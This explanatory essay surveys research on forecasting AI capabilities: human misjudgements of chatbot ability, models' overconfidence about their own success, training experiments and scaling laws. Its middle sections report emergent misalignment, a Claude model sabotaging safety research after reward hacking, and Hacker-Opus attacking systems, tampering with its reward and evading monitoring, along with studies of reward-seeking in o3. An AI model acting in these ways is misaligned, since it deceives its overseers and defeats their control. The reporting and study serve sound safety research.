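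On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, which was almost exactly right. But they put its chances at around 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, while its actual success rate barely changed. They were therefore too optimistic about easy problems and too pessimistic about hard ones. Forecasts fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.7 points for a person with every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem. People were also too certain about ChatGPT, and 43% of their forecasts for it were exactly 100%.

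Dreyfuss and Raux then revealed one result and asked for a new forecast on a different, hard problem. Their estimates imply that a success on a hard problem raised the forecast for ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both differences are in the direction that projection predicts.

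The correct slope was flat for this model and these problems, but the paper does not claim that human difficulty is irrelevant to AI in general. Expecting an unfamiliar system to fail more often on harder problems is a sensible first guess. It becomes a bias if people keep it after seeing evidence against it, and the paper's next experiment examined whether they do.

In one experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI and saw each result. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which yields 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 13.2 for using only the AI and 10.1 for using only people.

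Half the participants met a human-like AI named Morgan, and the others met a "black box". Fewer participants gave everything to the black box than to Morgan (15% against 34%), and more chose the best plan (73% against 55%). These groups had only 59 and 58 people. An earlier round with 309 participants also found that fewer people gave everything to the black box, but not that more chose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging which problems people find hard.

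In theory, someone who projects completely never settles on splitting the work, because they assume that whoever does better at one kind of problem has more ability and so does better at both. More than half the participants did split it, even with Morgan, so most participants either projected only partly or learned from the 60 results. The theory also implies that if AI improves steadily, people who project adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

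The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to a stock of answers vetted by humans. When it makes an error, it gives a good answer to a different question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges, and Dewey failed in the last two. One group saw misunderstandings that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The other group saw equally useless answers that no person would give, such as a discussion of baby food brands.

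Trust in the chatbot, Dewey, fell 75% more after strange errors than after understandable ones. Offered a link to either the chatbot or a list of articles, 39% of those who saw strange errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it, so the effect on actual use is much less certain than the effect on trust. Dreyfuss and Raux regard the loss of trust as a mistake because parents rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful. Results from one chatbot cannot show whether strange errors are generally a sign of a worse system.

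### A later study that found less

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested a similar prediction in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* by measuring how much people would pay to use an AI tool. They preregistered their hypotheses, publishing them before collecting data. Each of 577 US adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

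More errors lowered the bids, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.161).

This counts against a strong effect of projection on behaviour, but bids were an insensitive measure. Someone who cared only about the average payoff and expected the 90% success rate they had just seen would have bid $0.45. Participants bid $0.27, perhaps because they disliked the gamble or doubted that they could write a good prompt. Bids changed by only six cents when the tool made five errors instead of one, and the researchers had planned a sample that would probably detect a difference of five cents. The experiment was therefore unlikely to detect a modest response to where the tool failed.

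Participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be changed significantly more after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less when the tool had failed on five easy diagrams than when it had failed on five hard ones.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people mind strange errors less when the pattern is easy to see, just as people rely on calculators even though they are very unlike a person. Their participants saw ten results and a summary, with all the errors at one end of the range of difficulty, while the forecasters in the TIMSS experiment saw one result. If they are right, projection is strongest when people have little evidence, which would also explain why many participants learned to split the work with Morgan. The same reasoning limits what the survey of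 18,972 judgements can show about regular users, who see hundreds of answers. Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting such judgements over time, since people may come to understand the models better.

### Carlini's game and the question of expertise

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Nicholas Carlini, 2023) is a public game in which players read a question and enter the probability that GPT-4, as it was at launch, answered it correctly. Forecasts are scored by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the player gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.11 if GPT-4 succeeded and 2.30 if it failed, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.69 either way. Log loss penalises misplaced certainty much more than the Brier score does, and the largest penalty in the game, about 6.9, corresponds to being 99.9% sure of the wrong outcome.

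Carlini's results page gives other players' average loss on each of the 28 questions. Always answering 50% gives a loss of about 0.69, and players did worse than that on every question except two, one about the capital of France and one on integration by parts. Their mean loss over all 28 was about 1.40, twice as high as always answering 50%. They did especially badly at predicting whether the model could find the best move in tic-tac-toe.

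The players' average of 1.40 could come from poor knowledge or from excessive certainty. Somebody who was 99.9% sure every time, and right on four questions out of five, would score 1.38. A few extreme answers can also dominate the averages. Carlini chose the questions, and he asks for new ones that show surprising strengths and weaknesses of GPT-4, so the list is probably harder to forecast than everyday use.

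The players chose to take part, and many probably knew more about language models than the average person, but the page does not group them by expertise. Few experiments compare AI specialists with lay people on forecasts like these. The closest comparison in this section is the subgroup in the diagram study that rarely follows AI, but how often people follow AI reflects their interest, not their skill. Expertise in the work itself does not guarantee accurate forecasts either. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities.

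### Whether models forecast themselves better

A model's forecast of its own performance might be better informed than that of outsiders who cannot see how it works. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their probability of success on 1,140 Python coding tasks before any attempt, and ran the attempts separately. Every model was overconfident. Most had some ability to tell which tasks they would solve, giving those tasks higher probabilities on average. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models improved from one to the next.

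A second experiment tested whether experience would help. Each model received nine offers of work, one at a time, that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks of which the model could solve half, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to make money, mostly by turning down more offers. They barely improved at choosing which ones to accept. After repeated failures, every model still put its chance of success above 50%.

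The researchers' own expectations are a small example of expert forecasting. They expected newer models to do substantially better, forecasts to improve as a model worked through a long task, and models with extra reasoning training to be better calibrated. The results were mixed on the first expectation and mostly contradicted the other two. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning on the 1,140 single-step tasks, because a model could otherwise have solved a task before giving its forecast.

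Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and four chatbots to judge their own performance on trivia, predictions of future events and a drawing game. Both groups were overconfident before the tasks. Afterwards, people moved their estimates closer to their real scores, but the chatbots did not. Google's Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, then estimated that it had identified 14.

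Newer models tested in 2026 showed the same overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks and had another copy of the same model review each finished solution.

| Model | Average forecast after the work | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
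| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If each of the three models had given its own average forecast for every task, their Brier scores would have been 0.37, 0.47 and 0.31, all worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Seeing the finished work did not improve the forecasts. Those made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Asking several models did not help either, because before the work all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

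*Blind Spots* (October 2026) reports the same pattern on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Forecasts from the task description alone were too high by 13 to 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Every model forecast a lower success rate on the harder of the two benchmarks, but the forecasts fell by less than the actual success rates did.

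How overconfident a model looks depends on how hard the test is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of 11 models, which overall were 88% confident and 79% correct. One set of questions asked for a stranger's age at death, given only their sex and an age they had already reached, so official life tables supplied the true probabilities. When the answer had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, the models were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true chance of 92.0%.

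Psychologists have long known this "hard-easy effect" in people. It can arise when confidence changes too little with difficulty, even in people with no general tendency to overestimate themselves. The difficulty of the 100 software tasks therefore probably explains some of the huge gap, and easier tasks might show little or no overconfidence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that, for all 12 models it covers, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by more on hard tasks than on standard ones.

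On the age question, the stated confidence of models trained to reason step by step had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Reasoning models were no better on long coding tasks, but the two findings may be compatible. A model can work out how uncertain a lifespan is from general knowledge, while the outcome of a coding task depends on the model's own unseen weaknesses. Michael and colleagues also collected confidence along with the answer, which is easier for a model than forecasting before an attempt.

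*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave an answer a higher probability when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. Their confidence also barely separated right answers from wrong ones, whereas Michael and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with confidence. The two results come from different tests, and it is unclear which is more typical.

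A forecaster can use a model's past results to correct the average forecast. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts to fit the results, the typical gap between forecast and success rate fell from 42 percentage points to 1. But rescaling cannot improve the order in which a model ranks tasks, and that order was only slightly better than chance, so the corrected forecasts would be close to 35% for almost every task.

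## Training experiments that tested researchers' predictions

The volunteers in those experiments judged finished models from a few answers. Researchers who run training experiments have far more information. They choose the training data, test the same model before and after training, and can train a second copy on slightly altered data to isolate a cause. They should therefore be best placed to predict which untrained tasks the training will affect, but their accuracy is hard to measure because papers seldom report what the researchers had expected.

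### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave language models a small amount of extra training on programming conversations. In each one, a user who seems inexperienced asks for code, and the reply contains a security hole that nobody mentions. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the trained model advised a bored user to try random expired medications, gave money-making tips that all involved theft and violence, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

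Evans, who directs the research nonprofit TruthfulAI, explained the controls in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the team trained on nearly the same conversations with the security holes removed, the misbehaviour did not appear. It also mostly disappeared when the user in the training data had asked for insecure code, such as for a computer security class. The follow-up *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models. It was much weaker in less capable models, though other narrow sets of bad examples later produced it there too. Even GPT-4o changed only in part, and could answer the same question normally one time and maliciously another.

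Evans and colleagues also asked people to predict the result without telling them it had been surprising, and those people did not foresee it. Evans called this "a little survey" and gave no number of respondents or percentages. He knew of no theory that had predicted the effect and thought it surprised most researchers. This is good evidence that the result was unexpected, but one surprise cannot show overconfidence. A forecast that training will generalise in strange ways is too vague to score, so people who say afterwards that they always expected this deserve little credit.

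Evans has a partial explanation. A chatbot's network produces the replies of a character, the helpful assistant, and the extra training changes that character. The new character could be malicious only when writing Python, or malicious in general. Both would write the insecure code, so the training data hardly separates them, and the result depends on which was more probable beforehand:

P(bad in general | data) / P(bad only at code | data) ≈ P(bad in general) / P(bad only at code)

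Human writing contains many thoroughly bad characters and almost none who are unethical only when they write Python code. The explanation also fits the classroom control. An ordinary helpful assistant would write insecure code for a student who asked for it, so the model can fit this training without changing character. Evans does not consider the puzzle solved, because networks can also learn narrow, almost memorised habits.

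The idea has made later results easier to predict. Some of the same researchers trained a model to call birds by their 19th-century names, and it began to express 19th-century views on other subjects, such as that a woman's place is in the home. If bad examples affect other behaviour by changing the model's character, good examples should too. OpenAI researchers tested this by including a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being in a model's reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks of honesty, health advice and similar behaviour. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception and cheating.

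The size of emergent misalignment is less certain than its existence. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model seemed misaligned under the usual scoring method after training on several harmless datasets. The researchers then read the answers and found that the method had counted several types of response that did not fit the definition.

These experiments also changed the models' tendencies more than their skills. They are therefore a good test of specialists' foresight, but only indirect evidence about rapid generalisation, which concerns skills.

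### Cheating that spread and cheating that stayed put

Betley and colleagues wrote their bad training examples on purpose. Anthropic researchers then looked for the same effect in training more like Anthropic's own. According to Evans, they trained a Claude model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in ways unrelated to the tasks. When the researchers used it to help with safety research on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

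A forecaster who relied on that study would have expected Hacker-Opus to behave worse than it did. Anthropic trained Hacker-Opus, a large Claude model, in 2026 on 80 environments (task settings with automatic scoring) that the company knew were open to cheating. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that in simulated tests the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research. Astral Codex Ten adds that Hacker-Opus behaved no worse than the regular model on tasks that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, and that it refused to help with a terrorist plot until the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible.

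Similar training at one company had therefore made misbehaviour spread widely in one study and narrowly in another. One difference is that the earlier team also trained on synthetic documents, according to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a forum post whose own experiment produced cheating without the wider misbehaviour. Astral Codex Ten suggests another possible reason, which resembles the classroom control. If the model treats cheating as part of passing a graded exercise, training need not make its character worse in general. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result.

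Other evidence does not settle whether reward hacking leads to broader misalignment. In a comment on *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, OpenAI researchers quoted their finding that a model in one training run never took on a malicious persona, but that run had very little successful cheating that could have generalised. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the Anthropic studies because, as *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* notes, they lack the company's environments, training methods and models.

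Astral Codex Ten also describes a rule proposed by the blogger Nostalgebraist. Under this rule, reflexes such as a clickbait writing style spread from graded tasks to ordinary use, but long plans to reach a goal stay with the graded tasks where they are useful. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave more importance to the grader. He thinks models can hack an automatic check but can only flatter a grader that judges more loosely against a list of criteria, and that they correctly treat people as the looser kind. Both ideas fit the cases that prompted them. To turn them into forecasts, someone would have to use them before the next training run to name the behaviours it will spread.

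### Facts that models learned in one direction

In an older experiment, models generalised less than researchers expected. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on facts about invented celebrities, so the models could not have learned the answers in earlier training. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the researchers gave the models the description of somebody whose name had always come first, the right name was no more likely than random words.

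Nobody had published a forecast of this failure. Two members of the team came across it while working on another paper. Projecting from human abilities would have given the wrong prediction, because a person who can say what Daphne Barrington directed can usually also say who directed the film. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trace the failure to most words and names being rare, so that even trillions of words of text state many facts in only one order. Famous facts appear in both orders, which made the failure easy to miss in everyday use. A user who tried only famous facts would see a model answer in both directions and might wrongly conclude that it could reverse facts.

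Two months after the first paper, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) showed that the failure depended on the training method. After training on text that put descriptions before names, Llama, which learns by predicting the next piece of text, scored 0% when it had to produce a description from a name. GLM, which learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

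Golovneva and colleagues instead changed the data, using every text twice, once forwards and once with its words reversed but names and other chosen phrases kept intact. Their models did far better than standard ones on reversal tasks when trained with the same amount of computing power. When trained on the same amount of data, they also did better on standard tasks.

The reversal curse was a correct finding about one common way of training, but a sceptic who concluded from it in September 2023 that language models had a permanent limit would have extrapolated too far.

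### What Kimi kept after Moonshot removed the hacking data

Developers can also learn about transfer by removing training data. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing material about cyberattacks. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company took this material out of the text used in a middle stage of training and out of the reinforcement-learning environments, but kept general programming material.

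Moonshot used its own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities to compare the filtered model with a similar version that had kept the material. The filtered model scored 81.0% and the other scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web.

| Model | Success on the hacking test | Failure |
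|---|---|---|
| Previous Kimi | 33% | 67% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material removed | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| Similar version, hacking material kept | 90.5% | 9.5% |

The filtered model kept 48 of the 57.5 points that the unfiltered version had gained over the previous model, or about five sixths. The 9.5-point difference means that removing the data doubled the failure rate.

Most of the gain remained after the hacking examples were removed. If a model's abilities were isolated points around its training examples, as Thane Ruthenis argued in 2025, most of it should have disappeared. The most likely reason it remained is that hacking and programming require many of the same skills. To find a vulnerability, a model must read code closely and notice what its author overlooked, and ordinary debugging teaches a model to do both.

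Other possible reasons are that the filter missed relevant material and that general text from the first stage of training also contains knowledge about hacking. The rise from 33% reflects everything Moonshot changed between two models, so only the gap between 81.0% and 90.5% measures the effect of the filter. All three numbers come from one company's internal test.

NIST, the US standards agency, published results for the earlier Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a corporate network. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. An outside test of K3.1 Pro on the same attack would show whether its gain on single vulnerabilities also holds on long tasks. Even then, the evidence would cover only two related skills with easily checked results, not open-ended work.

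### Theories of which traits spread

Explanations that researchers fit to one result at a time are poor at predicting the next, so several groups are trying to derive which traits training will spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less frequent. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that, regardless of what the user or developer wanted.

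A much simpler model shows the reasoning. Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by a factor proportional to its success rate, and plain attempts succeed 50% of the time. A trick that suits one environment always succeeds there and doesn't help elsewhere. Guessing what the grader checks succeeds 60% of the time everywhere. The trick and grader-guessing each start at 1% of attempts. Relative to plain attempts, the trick doubles each round in its own environment, while grader-guessing grows by a factor of 1.2 per round in every environment.

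After 30 rounds in a single environment, the trick has grown by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion, and makes up nearly all attempts. If the developers spread the 30 rounds over ten environments, each trick gets three rounds and grows by a factor of only 8. Grader-guessing grows in all 30 rounds, by a factor of 1.2³⁰, or about 237. It then makes up about 69% of attempts in each environment, and the local trick makes up about 2%.

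The starting rate also matters. Grader-guessing would have reached only about 18% if it had begun at 0.1% of attempts. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how a model's habits before reinforcement learning affect the outcome, and describes a pattern in which behaviours that start out more common gain an advantage. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, finds in its own toy model that enough extra variety can make reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out rarer.

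Variety in training also helps useful skills generalise. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training on 64 variants of one software project with training on eight variants of each of eight projects, keeping computing power and the total number of environments fixed. The success rate on projects not used in training was 18.0% with one project and 26.1% with eight. If the theory is right, a developer who varies training to broaden a model's skills may also get more reward-seeking.

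Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking at different points in one training run. A model that pleases the grader behaves the same as one that serves its developers when the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training and trained each further on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed this. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

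| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared, with varying strength, across 14 coding tests in which the documents concerned only style, such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues first had to correct their method, which originally taught models the preferences of one party at a time. That version gave misleading results on test models built to please a known party, because the models inferred that party's wishes from those of whichever party the documents described. The team limits its claims to coding environments, where graders leave clear traces and developers train heavily.

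The o3 measurements fit the framework's prediction, but they appeared five months before the framework, so they don't count as a successful forecast. In December 2026, vigji (2026) ran a sharper test in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeating the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The framework might account for this if Olmo's training was shorter or less varied than o3's, but testing that explanation would require stating, before measuring, how much training should be enough and how varied it should be. Højmark and colleagues have published one general forecast, that reward-seeking will increase in future models.

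### How publication favours surprises

Well-known papers can make specialists seem wrong about training more often than they are, because researchers have more reason to write up a surprising result than an expected one. Suppose researchers run 200 training experiments and predict 180 of the outcomes correctly. If they publish 80% of the 20 surprises and 10% of the rest, readers see 16 surprises and 18 expected results. Almost half of the published results are surprises, although the researchers were wrong only 10% of the time.

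The famous cases seem to have been selected in this way. Berglund's colleagues found the reversal curse by accident, and Evans's team ran its survey because the team already had a striking result. Failures to reproduce an effect attract less attention. When vigji didn't find the effect in Olmo, he called this "bad for my research" and published it as a short forum post.

Selection can also work in the other direction, because a company that reports on its own safety training has an incentive to publish the methods that worked as it hoped. Both the beneficial-trait result and the Kimi comparison come from the companies that built the models. The published cases therefore show that large surprises happen in both directions, but not how often.

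### Forecasts scored on every run

A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing a set of experiments first, forecasting all of them and counting every result. Several groups did something close to this in 2026, mostly with automatic forecasters. The forecasting question has to be precise. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), for example, a model receives the full specification of one experiment and must give its median estimate of the gain from that run, so it cannot answer with a best case or a vague statement of confidence.

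*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicted the results of more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs on one Qwen model from a description of the data and a short trial run, and did better than extrapolating from a run stopped early. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al., 2026) used the early part of a run to extrapolate the final change in a model's weights. This made training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. Both methods need some training to take place before they can make a forecast.

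Forecasting from a description alone is harder. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked small models which of two research ideas would work better, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so guessing would score 25%. Without training on the task, two models scored 25.31% and 30.02%. The best trained model scored 67.49% on a set of comparisons built by other researchers. That is good enough to help rank ideas, but the model still got about one in three comparisons wrong.

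Much stronger models did poorly at a related task. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 saw a run's scores so far and forecast the later ones. Their skill scores were −0.11, −0.05 and −0.16, where 0 means doing as well as a baseline that assumes the score won't change. None of these is clearly different from 0. All the models did better than the baseline on two of the eight sources of runs, so their skill depended on the kind of run.

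Full context raised GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 27% and did not clearly improve the other two models' forecasts. When a run had stopped improving, the models tended to forecast further gains that did not occur. Overconfident forecasts of rapid progress err in the same direction, although here the error concerns a single run over a short period.

Emergent misalignment raised the question of what training will change besides the behaviour it targets. Forecasts of a run's later scores, or of which of two ideas will work better, don't address this. For a fair test, researchers would need to choose a list of unrelated tasks before training, estimate the probability that the model's results on each will change, and commit to publishing the scores even if nothing surprising happens.

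## Scaling studies and what can be extrapolated from smaller models

Developers usually train smaller models and extrapolate from them before they commit to an expensive training run. In a scaling study, researchers train or collect models of many sizes, fit a curve that links size to performance, and use it to forecast the performance of a model larger than any they have measured. People who forecast rapid generalisation often rely on such curves, reasoning that if size has brought steady gains so far, more size will bring gains on nearly everything.

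### The scaling law for text prediction

The best-established scaling curve describes loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. It is the log loss from Carlini's forecasting game, applied to the model's probabilities for the next piece of text, and it is averaged over a large collection of text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law when developers add parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), training text or computing power. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Most researchers now use a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022:

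loss = ε + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of training text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from small models. As *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains, ε is the loss of an ideal model, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms are the loss added by limited network size and limited training.

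Training takes roughly C = 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOPs), so a developer with a fixed computing budget must divide it between a larger network (N) and more text (D). With the best division, the avoidable loss (the part above ε) shrinks in proportion to C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β). If α and β were both 0.3, γ would be 0.15, so ten times as much computing power would remove 29% of the avoidable loss and a hundred times as much would halve it. A model with a loss of 3.0, of which 2.0 is unavoidable, would improve to 2.71 and 2.50 respectively.

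Avoidable loss plotted against compute on logarithmic scales forms a straight line, which is easy to extend. The trend is plausibly this regular because loss averages over so many predictions that the oddities of single ones largely cancel out, every small improvement lowers it a little, and training directly minimises it. But according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why avoidable loss follows a power law in particular.

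The scaling formula summarises past runs, and experts have drawn wrong conclusions from fits like it. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the size of the network much faster than the amount of data, while Hoffmann's team found that both should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that developers under-trained several early language models because they followed the older advice. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters and how carefully to tune small models.

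Forecasters also need to know how loss, or model size, relates to performance on downstream tasks, the tasks people care about. A fall in loss from 2.71 to 2.50 does not show whether a model can now balance a company's books.

### The dispute over emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

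Wei and colleagues used three-digit addition and subtraction as one of their examples. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. The skill appeared at different sizes in the two families, and Wei and colleagues warned against treating the size as a fixed property of the skill.

A flat scaling curve can also lead sceptics to underestimate larger models. Even at its full 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and about eight times the training compute, later beat chance on the same test.

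Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a task needs L correct steps in a row, such as the L digits of a sum, and that the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

probability of completing the task = p^L

A score that gives no credit for a partly correct answer can stay near zero while p improves steadily, and then climb fast. For ten steps:

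| Accuracy on each step | Steps right out of ten, on average | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

On a task that requires ten correct steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% raises the task score from 35% to 90%. A forecaster who looks only at the task score can therefore forecast too low or too high. Suppose each new model halves the error rate per step, so that step accuracy goes from 60% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%. Extending a straight line through the first two task scores gives 21% for the third model, which scores 35%. Extending one through the third and fourth gives 85% for the fifth, which scores 78%.

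Small tests make the rise look even sharper. A model with a true score of 0.6% will more often than not score zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wholly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give full marks or nothing.

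Steps are seldom independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model fails every step on one task in ten and none on the rest, its step accuracy and task score are both 90%. The 35% figure applies when errors are independent.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were flat. They did not think this settled the matter, because it did not let anyone predict the size at which scores would rise.

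Some sharp changes may also be real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an information-retrieval puzzle that a network can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, however its answers are scored. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), some jumps persist under continuous scores. Copies of a model that differ only in their random starting point sometimes split into those that learn the task and those that do not.

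The scoring dispute matters less to a forecaster than whether something measurable in small models changes before the task score does. In arithmetic, accuracy on individual steps does this, but few people can list the steps involved in advising a client on a tax appeal, let alone measure a small model's accuracy on each one.

### Why smoother scores were not enough

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined whether the scoring rule alone explains why task performance is harder to predict than loss. They tested five model families on multiple-choice questions from 12 benchmarks. At each stage of calculating a score, from the loss on each question to the final mark, they checked how closely the result tracked training compute.

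A model's probability for the correct answer correlated well with compute. On one science benchmark, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the probability was measured relative to those of the wrong answer choices, and it fell further when answers were scored only as right or wrong.

Forecasting whether a larger model will answer a multiple-choice question correctly requires predicting how the probability of each wrong answer changes with size, as well as that of the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% on a question with four choices. If it spreads the other 60% evenly, each wrong answer gets 20% and the model chooses correctly. If it puts all 60% on one tempting wrong answer, it chooses that answer instead. Changes in the wrong answers' probabilities do not reliably cancel out over many questions,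 because each change matters only when a wrong answer is close to overtaking the right one.

The 2024 paper also qualifies the 2023 one by showing that a smooth curve can still be hard to extrapolate. In the 2023 paper, replacing all-or-nothing scoring with the Brier score made some sharp rises disappear. But the Brier score did not restore the link with compute, because it too depends on the wrong answers.

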